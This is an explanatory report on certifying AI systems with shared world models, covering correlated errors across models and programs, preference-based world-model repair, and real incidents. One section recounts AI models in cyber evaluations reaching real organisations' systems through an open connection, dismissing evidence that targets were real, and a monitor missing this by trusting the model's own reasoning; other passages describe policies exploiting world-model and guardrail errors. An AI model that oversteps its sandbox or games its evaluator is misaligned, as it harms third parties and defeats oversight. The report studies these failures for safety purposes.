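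Penalties and ensembles both depend on the networks making different predictions where they are wrong. The networks in Kurutach and colleagues' ensembles were trained on the same data and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. Networks trained on the same driving records can therefore give the same wrong figure for icy bridges, as the theories about winter roads did, and then the penalty is small and MOReL does not stop.

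### Repairing a world model with preferences

In *RENEW* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, who also worked on *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, try to correct the world model instead of keeping policies away from areas where it is unreliable. They reason that people can easily spot a gross error, such as an object passing through a wall, even if they could not demonstrate the correct behaviour.

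In this method, a person watches two short simulated clips and must choose the more realistic one, even if the other is more successful. In one example from the paper, a player reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps along the corridors. Someone judging success might choose the first clip, and training on that answer would strengthen the error.

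Each answer adjusts the world model directly. If ℓ<sub>A</sub> and ℓ<sub>B</sub> are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the events in clips A and B, the method sets

P(A is more realistic) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ℓ<sub>A</sub> − ℓ<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Training changes the model so that these probabilities fit the answers, which makes realistic events more likely in the model and unrealistic ones less likely.

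A single answer carries little information. Starting from scratch, the basic method needed about a million answers to predict as well as a model trained on 1,000 real transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows). RENEW makes better use of the answers by starting most clips in states where the three networks in an ensemble disagree, and it measures the disagreement again after each round of training.

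The main repair test used mazes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained each network on 500 recorded transitions, then gave both versions of the method 1,600 answers. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before repair | Basic method | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
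| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW's lead is clear in the two smaller mazes, but in the larger ones the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. With 100,000 answers, RENEW also halved the remaining error on a small sliding-tile puzzle, from 0.419 to 0.207. On Sokoban, a box-pushing game, the basic method raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that the basic method overwrites what the model already predicts correctly.

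The results were less favourable to RENEW on two control tasks with continuous positions and speeds, which are closer to driving. When both methods were given the most training steps, the basic method had a lower error than RENEW on both tasks, at 0.0004 against 0.0050 for a car climbing a hill and 15.1 against 18.6 for a swinging two-part arm. Disagreement between networks is a less reliable sign of error in continuous spaces, and these tasks are small enough for random sampling to cover.

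These experiments used a program instead of human judges. It knew the true rules and always chose the more realistic clip. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured the model's prediction errors, not how well policies trained in the repaired model actually performed. A lower error rate should leave fewer errors to exploit, but a policy may need only one, such as a wall that the model lets it walk through. In the 20 × 20 maze, about 5 per cent of transitions were still wrong after repair.

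Human judges would also have trouble detecting the bridge error. Clips of a dry winter bridge and an icy one both look realistic. The model shows them at the wrong rates, which nobody can see by comparing two clips.

### Robots trained inside video models

Newer world models generate video. Given a camera image and a robot's planned movements, they predict what the camera will show next. Several projects in 2026 used such models to train robot policies that take images and written instructions as input.

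Long simulations are a problem here too. *WoVR* (2026) describes how small errors build up until the video shows a robot completing a task with movements that would fail in reality. Training then rewards those movements. To limit this, *WoVR* starts simulations near decisive moments, such as contact with an object, so that the model has less to predict before them.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) presents a method that updates the video model along with the policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that the method feeds the improved policy's runs back into the model because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. Certification could face the same problem, because a regulator would want to keep the reference world model fixed for a while so that results stay comparable, and developers would keep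 changing their policies in the meantime.

*HaWMPO* (2026) adds a second network that estimates how unreliable each eight-frame piece of video is. This network learns from comparisons of generated and real recordings on visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality. It can help with obvious faults, but a video might score well on all four measures and still show a firm grip where the object would have slipped. The second network is also a learned model, so a policy might exploit its errors, as Bengio and colleagues feared an agent might do with a guardrail.

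Most of these defences would do little about a shared blind spot of the bridge kind:

| Defence | Most useful when | Effect on the error about icy bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Short simulations | Small errors build up over many steps | Little, since the figure for ice is wrong from the first step |
| Ensemble with random switching | Each network makes different errors | Little if all networks learned from the same records |
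| Penalty or stop for uncertainty | The model has little data and its uncertainty is high | Little, since the networks agree |
| More randomness | A policy relies on precise predictions | Some, if the extra randomness produces more ice |
| Preferences between clips | A single clip looks wrong | Little, since every clip looks plausible |
| New data from the current policy | Real trials are cheap and safe | Can correct the error, but only after vehicles have crossed real bridges |

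### Video models as judges

The work closest to certification uses a world model to rate finished policies. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the views of four cameras on a two-armed robot. They rated eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a box, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

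For familiar conditions, the team used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people watched the videos to decide whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and predicted success rose with real success, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

The team then tested the best version in scenes with a new background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the unfamiliar object most. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. When the simulator ranked two conditions in the wrong order, their real success rates differed little. The largest such difference for each condition, averaged across conditions, was 0.06, or 6 percentage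 points.

These are good results for choosing between policies, but neither measure would reveal a false pass. The world model in the bridge example would score perfectly on both, yet it passes an unsafe design.

The simulator could underestimate danger as well as success, because a simulated robot that fails to reach a block may also fail to reach the hand beside it. Its low predicted success rates therefore don't show that its safety predictions are conservative.

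The team separately tested for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes with hazards. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it closed one that had scissors lying on it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way, so the simulator can find real hazards without putting anyone at risk. But the team does not report how often the simulator misses hazards, and a certifier that misses them can pass unsafe systems.

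An evaluation of this size could not show that a policy meets a strict limit on harm. Even if 1,600 independent trials of one policy had caused no harm, they would rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 530, at 95 per cent confidence. The simulator also still has obvious faults. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

The rated policies had learned from human demonstrations on real robots, and the team does not describe any training against the simulator. The good agreement between predicted and real success is therefore evidence only for using the simulator to select policies, not to optimise them. Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers show how much agreement can worsen when policies are trained inside the model. A useful follow-up would be to train the same robot policies inside the Veo simulator and compare predicted and real success again.

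### From one policy to a fleet

These experiments provide little evidence about whether many policies would fail together. Most follow one policy at a time, usually trained in a world model built for it. The Gemini Robotics Team rated eight policies in the same simulator, but all eight were versions of one design, and the team reports how often each succeeded without reporting whether they failed in the same scenes.

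The Doom task would be a cheap place to study a fleet. Researchers could train one world model, keep it fixed, and use it as the certifier, with survival for 750 steps as the pass mark. They would then need three groups of, say, 100 controllers each, with a similar mix of designs and training methods:

- **Tested only:** developers train the controllers without the certifier, which then judges the finished designs.
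- **Trained on the shared certifier:** each controller learns inside the certifier's world model.
- **Trained on separate certifiers:** each controller learns inside its own world model, built from different recordings but about equally accurate, and has to pass there.

Every approved controller would then play the real game from the same 1,000 starting situations. Comparing false passes in the first two groups would show how much optimisation worsens them. Comparing the last two groups would show whether sharing a certifier makes controllers fail in the same situations.

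Suppose each approved controller fails in 50 of the 1,000 situations. Two controllers would share 2.5 failures on average if their failures were independent, and 50 if they always failed together. Some situations are hard for any controller, so even controllers from separate certifiers might share 8 failures. If those trained on the shared certifier had 30 in common, the shared world model would probably be the cause of most of the difference.

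Most controllers may learn the same trick and fail together if that trick is much easier to find than the rest. But if the world model has many errors that are about equally rewarding to exploit, different training methods may find different ones, and the failures may be spread out. The experiment could also vary the amount of training, since controllers might start with different tricks and later converge on the most rewarding one.

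## Measurements of how often separately built models make the same errors

Requiring every system to pass several certifiers gives much less protection if separately built models often make the same mistakes. Nobody has measured how often this happens with certifiers, but software engineers have studied a similar question since the 1980s by giving many programmers the same task.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

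In **N-version programming**, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The system runs every version and follows the majority. The usual calculation of its reliability assumes that versions written separately fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The decision depends on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

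Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed together.

In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results after rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes.

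Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual faults more easily than common misconceptions. If so, debugging improves each program, but the faults that remain are mainly those the programs share. Audits of world models could have the same effect, since an auditor is most likely to miss what the modellers also missed.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown that programs can fail together even if their authors share nothing except the task. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. For two programs chosen independently,

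P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two models failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be only the square of the average failure probability. The variance in difficulty is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard, so any difference in difficulty among them makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

The effect can be very large. In the earlier example of five independent certifiers, an unsafe system with a 10 per cent chance of passing each had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five. Suppose that 1 unsafe system in 10 exploits a hazard that is hard to model, such as ice on bridges, and has a 90 per cent chance of passing each certifier, while the rest have a 1.1 per cent chance of passing each. Each certifier still passes 10 per cent of unsafe systems on average, but about 6 per cent of unsafe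 systems pass all five.

Majority voting can make errors more likely on hard inputs. If each program has a 90 per cent chance of failing on some input, a majority vote among three will fail 97 per cent of the time, and a vote among five 99 per cent. Requiring systems to pass every certifier avoids this problem.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the theory to programs developed by different methods and shows that such diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. With the figures above, 8.1 per cent of unsafe systems pass both certifiers if the same systems are hard for both. If a different tenth of the systems is hard for each certifier, only 0.2 per cent pass both, which is below the 1 per cent expected from independent errors.

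A regulator would struggle to prove that two certifiers are this different. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two certifiers both wrongly pass fewer than one unsafe system in a million, a regulator would need to test them on about 3 million unsafe systems without a single joint error.

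### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI coding agents make it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave them the same missile task. They made 69 attempts, using different combinations of five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 admission tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million inputs that followed.

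| Programs | Inputs on which two or more failed | Expected with independent failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students | 1,255 | 126 | 10 |
| 48 by AI agents | 429 | 115 | 3.7 |
| The 18 in Python | 419 | 24 | 17 |
| The 17 in Rust | 419 | 4.9 | 85 |
| The 13 in Pascal | 419 | 2.7 | 155 |

The ratio for all 48 programs makes the AI agents look more independent than they were, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs. Chance overlaps between its failures and those of the other programs account for about three-quarters of the 115 expected joint failures. The ratios for Rust and Pascal are far higher.

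Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several coding tools. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were in different languages and had both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

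Ron and colleagues still consider N-version programming useful. They took majority votes in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, the one very faulty program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs easily outvote it. Voting does not correct the geometry mistake when two programs in a group share it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

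*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of tasks. The researchers collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 language models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed a few basic tests and compared how often pairs of the remaining solutions failed the same tests. If two programs each fail 4 of 20 tests, they would share 0.8 failures on average by chance.

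On ordinary tests, 66 per cent of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. The share rose to 72 per cent on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, changing the language made a small difference, and changing the model helped most, but the failures were still far from independent. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the gain possible with independent failures.

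Programs that looked different could still fail for the same reason, so regulators who judge two world models by how different their code or architecture looks could miss errors the models share.

These experiments cannot fully establish whether the AI models make the same errors because they learned them from similar training data or because some tests are hard for any programmer. Training the models on different data would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

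### Five models and one set of records

World models learn largely from data, so two of them may share an error because they learned from the same records. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the probability that all *k* models give the wrong answer on a given input. Each model must be accurate overall, but their few errors can still fall on the same inputs.

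Let *q* be the probability that a single model is wrong on the input. If developers train *k* models on independent samples, the probability that all are wrong is *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. For five models and a *q* of 20 per cent, that probability is about 0.03 per cent.

Training five models on the same sample may achieve much less. Cohen and colleagues distinguish two sources of error:

- **The sample:** one sample in five is unrepresentative, and every model trained on it gets the input wrong. All five models are then wrong 20 per cent of the time, however often developers retrain them.
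- **The random choices in training:** for any sample, one training run in five gives the wrong answer. Five new runs are then all wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time.

A single model has the same 20 per cent error rate in both cases, so its error rate cannot be used to predict whether retraining will help. The ensembles in the robot experiments relied on differences in starting weights and the order of training examples, and these differences can correct only errors that come from training.

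The clearest case of an error caused by the sample is a group missing from the data. If a group makes up a fraction *p* of the population, it is absent from *n* random records with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For example, if 1 driving record in 1,000 comes from a certain type of bridge, the chance that a random sample includes no such bridge is 37 per cent for 1,000 records and 0.7 per cent for 5,000.

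Five models trained on the same 1,000 records therefore have a 37 per cent chance of all lacking the bridge. If each has its own 1,000 records, the chance that all five lack it is again 0.7 per cent, because they have 5,000 records between them. Training every model on all 5,000 records would give the same figure, so the protection against a missing group comes from the additional data rather than from separate models.

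Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this need for data in general. A model can guess which unseen cases are exceptions, but flagging too many makes it inaccurate. In their construction, when the key example is missing, all the models err together at least half the time. The amount of data must therefore grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models err. Reducing the chance of missing the bridge to one in a million takes about 13,800 records.

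They also identify a condition under which retraining on one sample does help. A learning method is pointwise replicable with parameter ρ if, with its random choices held fixed, it gives the same answer on two independent samples with probability at least 1 − ρ. If *q* is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of sample,

P(all *k* models are wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)<sup>*k*</sup>.

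With *q* = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the bound is 0.03 per cent. But the bound may fail for up to 10 per cent of samples, and a regulator cannot tell from the models alone whether the sample used was one of these. Replicable methods also need much more data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that separate samples are better unless the number of models is very large or developers need replicability for another reason.

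The result also applies to pretrained models, where many developers start from a large general model and adapt it to their task. Suppose that 1 general model in 10 has a flaw that gives each model adapted from it a 90 per cent chance of making a particular error, and that models adapted from the rest have a 1.1 per cent chance of making the same error. Five certifiers adapted from one general model then have about a 6 per cent chance of all making the error. If they are adapted from five independently trained general models, the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

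These are theorems about yes-or-no predictions, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments. The benefit of separate samples also assumes that each sample can contain the missing group. If every driving company avoids bridges in freezing weather, new records from another company will have the same gap.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Measurements on language models suggest that errors by models from different companies are only partly independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors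 even when their companies and architectures differed.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports a similar result from Goel and colleagues in 2025. They found that models' agreement on mistakes, after allowing for chance, rises as the models become more capable. Ghanem also cites a study of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62 per cent of the programs had security flaws and the models made broadly the same errors.

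The coding experiments gave partly opposite results. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But they tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, and several of their 12 models were small or old. For certifiers, agreement on the wrong answer matters more. If one world model puts too little ice on bridges and another puts too much, both are wrong, but the second will still reject the unsafe vehicle.

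Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often several systems fail the same people, compared with the rate expected by chance. Sharing training data reliably made these shared failures more common. Results for sharing a pretrained model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted the model to each task. Cohen and colleagues cite the work as support for the idea that shared components lead to shared failures. The mixed results are a reason to measure the effect of a shared pretrained model in each case.

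Asking more models may not reveal a shared mistake. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) cites research by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues in which polling models for the truth sometimes did no better than taking a single answer, and could amplify the models' shared misconceptions. Attacks can also cause shared errors, because inputs that mislead one model often mislead others.

### An independent source or a different model?

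Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, compared the value of using a different model with that of using a different source of evidence. They studied AI agents that propose actions on a computer system, such as restarting a failed job. Two checks had to approve each action before it went ahead. The second check used either the same AI model as the first or a different one, and read either data with the same origin as the first check's data or an independent copy.

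The test covered 48 types of task with deliberately introduced faults, such as out-of-date data. Two different models approved 62.9 per cent of unsafe proposals when they read data with the same origin, and 22.9 per cent with an independent source. Across the whole comparison, changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by 11.3.

This is the most direct experimental evidence here on how to choose a second certifier, but the size of the effect may not hold in other settings. Zheng and colleagues built many of the faults into the shared data, which makes an independent source look better. The checking models were small and unreliable, and the effect did not reappear in a separate test on financial documents. One model also wrongly rejected more safe proposals when it read the independent copy (27 per cent) than when it read the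 shared data (12 per cent).

Correct evidence can go out of date between the check and the action. When Zheng and colleagues changed the data in that interval, earlier checks failed to prevent unsafe actions. They recorded no unsafe effects in 216 trials with a complete check at the moment of execution. Two certifiers with excellent weather data could likewise both approve a vehicle in autumn and miss a change to a bridge in winter.

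### Counting possible causes of failure

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that systems count separate possible causes of failure instead of reviewers. Its measure is the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and three of the five read the same temperature feed, the measure is one, because a single fault in that feed could affect all three.

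Adding a sixth reviewer while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the measure, because the same three reviewers can still approve the action. Learning more about the sources can lower it, for example if two reviewers use data services that seemed separate but turn out to copy the same database.

He and Yu prove these properties and run simulations in which they specify how faults spread. They have published 120 test tasks, but have not yet shown that the method prevents errors by real AI reviewers. The count also includes only causes that someone has listed. If two world models omit the air below a bridge because their designers learned from the same textbook, a record of data sources may show them as fully separate.

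*The Honest Quorum Problem* points out that reviewers can follow every rule of a voting system and still agree on an unsafe change. He and Yu therefore want operators to use test cases to estimate an upper limit on the number of honest reviewers who wrongly approve the same action, whatever the reason. Suppose one of ten reviewers may be malicious and up to four others may share an error. An unsafe action could then get five approvals, so the system must require at least six. If three honest reviewers and the malicious one might withhold approval from a safe action, that action is certain to get only six approvals, so six is the only threshold that works. If a fifth honest reviewer could share the error, no threshold would work.

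This is also a design argument, and its limit on shared errors is only as reliable as the test cases it is based on. It is still more reasonable than assuming that models from different companies make independent judgements.

### What a second certifier must not share

A second certifier adds protection against a blind spot only if it does not depend on what caused the blind spot. The evidence is strongest for giving the certifiers separate data, but other parts they share can undo the benefit.

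| Shared by both certifiers | Error that could pass both | Basis for the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Records, sensors or data suppliers | Bridges are missing or wrongly measured | Theorems, an experiment with approval checks, and measurements of shared training data |
| A pretrained model | An old misconception survives adaptation | A theorem, but mixed measurements |
| Method and expert assumptions | Both leave out the air below the deck | Theory and experiments with separately written programs |
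| Safety specification | Both permit the same unacceptable outcome | Follows directly from using the same standard |

If the first certifier for driving relies on ordinary driving records, a useful second one might combine temperature sensors on real bridges with a physical model of heat flow. Another company's neural network trained on the same records would add much less. The bridge sensors should also have a separate supplier, or one calibration fault could cause errors in both certifiers.

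The second certifier, like the reserve model for final checks described earlier, should not be used in training. Otherwise the search for a passing design will favour vehicles that exploit errors the two models share.

A regulator can test part of this separation before relying on it. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses flaws made by a particular AI system with how often it misses flaws planted independently. The same comparison would work for two certifiers. Suppose the second certifier misses 10 per cent of a broad set of planted hazards, but 60 per cent of those that the first also missed. The chance of both missing a hazard is then six times what independence predicts, and the regulator should use the measured figure. Ghanem hypothesises more broadly that AI systems which build, defend and test software will fail together, but notes that nobody has yet tested this across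 all three roles.

Planted hazards include only those the testers thought of. To find others, the regulator would have to compare both models with measurements from randomly chosen places, including bridges where neither model predicts ice.

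## Cases in which many parties relied on one test or model

Nobody has yet used a shared certifier for AI systems, so the closest real-world evidence comes from other tests and models that many parties relied on. In some of these cases the shared error was accidental and nobody tried to exploit it, while in others companies spent years designing their products around it.

### A test network with an open connection

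Irregular, an Israeli company, tests the hacking ability of new AI models before their developers release them. In 2026 its clients included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In a typical exercise, a model attacks the simulated network of a fictional company and tries to find a hidden piece of information. Some of these exercises were meant to run without internet access, and Anthropic and OpenAI told their models that they had none. But the connection was open, and in a few runs the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

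Several organisations relied on Irregular's test environment and shared a false assumption about it that none of them had checked. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. The case is relevant here because of this shared error, although it did not involve learned world models or gaming.

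In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access. Within a day it had found six runs that reached three real organisations. Anthropic could at first contact only two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident with OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026).

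| Developer | Date of public account | What it reported | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, extended in September | Four incidents in seven runs | A misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, and later also faults in the models' reasoning |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A real website with the same name as the fictional target | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | One outside service | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
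| Google | 18 September | Three companies | The model thought the real sites were part of the test |

Pardesi and Dey of Reuters reported the statement in which Meta gave its explanation. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Sabin (2026) reports Google's confirmation in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

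In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces all its clients' disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real web address. This fits OpenAI's account. But Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and it mentions a matching name in only one. The difference affects the repair because withdrawing one scenario solves the problem of a badly chosen name, but an open connection could affect every scenario in the same environment.

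The companies also give different causes. OpenAI and Meta blame a misconfiguration. Irregular blames human error for the choice of name, and argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers have internet access. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards. Each side may have assumed that the other had settled them.

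### Why the open connection went unnoticed

Irregular estimates that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found a similarly low rate of six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The failures had one cause but did not happen all at once.

Such rare failures are hard to find by reading records. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 transcripts would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding an incident. Irregular adds that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Yet a single attempt to open a public website from inside the environment could have revealed the internet connection.

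Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had found while collecting material for an outside review. This was the earliest known incident, and it had gone unnoticed for about half a year. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, covering far more than the original tests, and found no further cases of similar severity.

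The same assessment changed Anthropic's July suggestion that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic now thinks that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed part of one run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false assumption created the opportunity for the attacks, but it does not fully explain them.

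Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reviews a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the reasoning's description of the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on a system's own description of its environment can therefore share that system's mistakes, even if the monitor is a separate program.

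### Repair and disclosure

Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It now plans to check fictional names again before each run, because someone may register a matching web address after the test is written. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers must confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and a monitor must watch each run live. Prompts must include an instruction not to use the internet, instead of a statement that the model has no access. The instruction still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open.

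The US government has since issued advice for the whole industry. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including verifying and strengthening containment before AI agents resume work after an incident.

The problem was fixed quickly once it was found, but the public learned about it slowly. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem. Google had known about its three incidents since late July but confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper report. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google thought public disclosure was unnecessary because the affected companies had suffered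 no damage.

A shared certifier would create a similar problem. Its operator would know which developers an error affected, but each developer would know only about its own systems. The SC Media opinion piece *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that clients should be able to find out months later whether their tests went through a faulty configuration. To give developers the same right, a certifier would have to record which version of the world model and its data each approval depended on. Without that record, a regulator could not tell which systems to recheck.

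### Two checks with one list of codes

A shared error can also defeat checks designed to be independent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes this in software that compares two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT). Among other things, the software counted objects that one catalogue lists as gone and the other as still in orbit.

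To guard against mistakes, a Python program and a query in another language each calculated every published number. The program worked from the source files, while the query searched a database of 2.3 million facts built from those files. If the results differed, the software stopped with an error. The two methods agreed on all seven published counts, but three of those counts were wrong. The worst error was in the number of objects whose status was in dispute, which both methods put at 932, while the best current figure is 220.

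GCAT gives each record a status code, such as DK for docking or E for explosion. The software had a list of codes that meant an object was gone, and treated objects with any other code as still in orbit. But a GCAT record covers only one phase of an object's flight, and the code names the event that ended that phase. For example, GCAT's record of Gemini 8 ends at its docking with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its later landing. Both catalogues are right, but the software counted a disagreement. Codes for docking, transfer and similar events accounted for 640 of the 932 cases.

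Both calculations took the list of codes from the same file, so they had to give each code the same meaning for every object. A further check with separate software gave 3,564 results, the sum of six of the seven counts. This check had only counted the same items again, but Rovai took the result as confirmation at the time.

The other two wrong counts had simpler causes. The software never fetched one of GCAT's files, which raised a count of missing objects from 622 to 900. It also did not use a field in CelesTrak's data, which made the other count too high by ten. Comparing the two calculations could not reveal either error.

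Rovai found the error by looking at the data again, because the results seemed thin, and then reading GCAT's definitions of its codes. No alarm had flagged it. The first correction reduced the count from 932 to 261, but it wrongly treated every explosion and collision as the end of an object. GCAT keeps the later history of such objects, including surviving fragments, in another file that the software had not read. Including that history removed 42 objects from the count and added one, for a total of 220.

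By then Rovai had built three automatic checks to prevent a repeat, but none of them flagged the second error. One checked that every code had a category, but not that the category was right. Another grouped the disagreements by type. Its table showed the problem, but Rovai read the table as confirming the correction.

The software would have worked much better if it had assigned no status to codes that nobody had classified. It would then have counted 208 disagreements, all of which the later histories confirm. Most of its errors came from treating "unclassified" as "still in orbit". A world model that predicts no harm wherever it lacks information would have the same fault.

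Rovai also asked three Claude models to write a second check of the faulty count. Of 75 attempts, 72 repeated the wrong figure of 932. Of the 30 attempts whose prompts included GCAT's definitions, 29 still gave that figure. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the error, by stopping at codes it could not classify.

This is a small experiment on one task with one family of models, and Rovai also built the software under test. The models could see the faulty code, so copying may explain more of the result than any misconception they shared from training. Builders of a world model may copy errors in the same way, so a regulator who wants an independent second model should not give them the first one as a starting point.

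### Cars designed for a predictable test

Nobody gained from the errors in Irregular's environment or the satellite software, but European car makers had strong reasons to exploit the differences between a laboratory test and driving on the road.

Until 2017, regulators measured the fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions of new car models with the New European Driving Cycle, a laboratory test of about 20 minutes in which every car followed the same sequence of speeds. The results helped determine whether a maker met its EU emissions target, how much tax owners paid in many countries, and what fuel consumption buyers could expect.

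The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared these results with fuel records for about a million cars, collected from drivers, leasing companies and motoring magazines. On average, cars sold in 2001 emitted about 9 per cent more CO₂ on the road than their official figure, and cars sold in 2015 emitted about 42 per cent more. The official average for new cars fell by 29 per cent over this period, from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre. Applying the ICCT's percentages to these averages gives a fall on the road of only 8 per cent, from about 185 to 170 grams.

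Makers could widen the gap legally because the rules allowed a range of test conditions, and they learned to choose the most favourable ones. They could test the car in a warm room with a fully charged battery, and use flattering measurements of its air and rolling resistance. They could also declare a CO₂ figure up to 4 per cent below the measured one. Other differences, such as air conditioning use on the road, involved no gaming, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew so much while the test stayed nearly the same.

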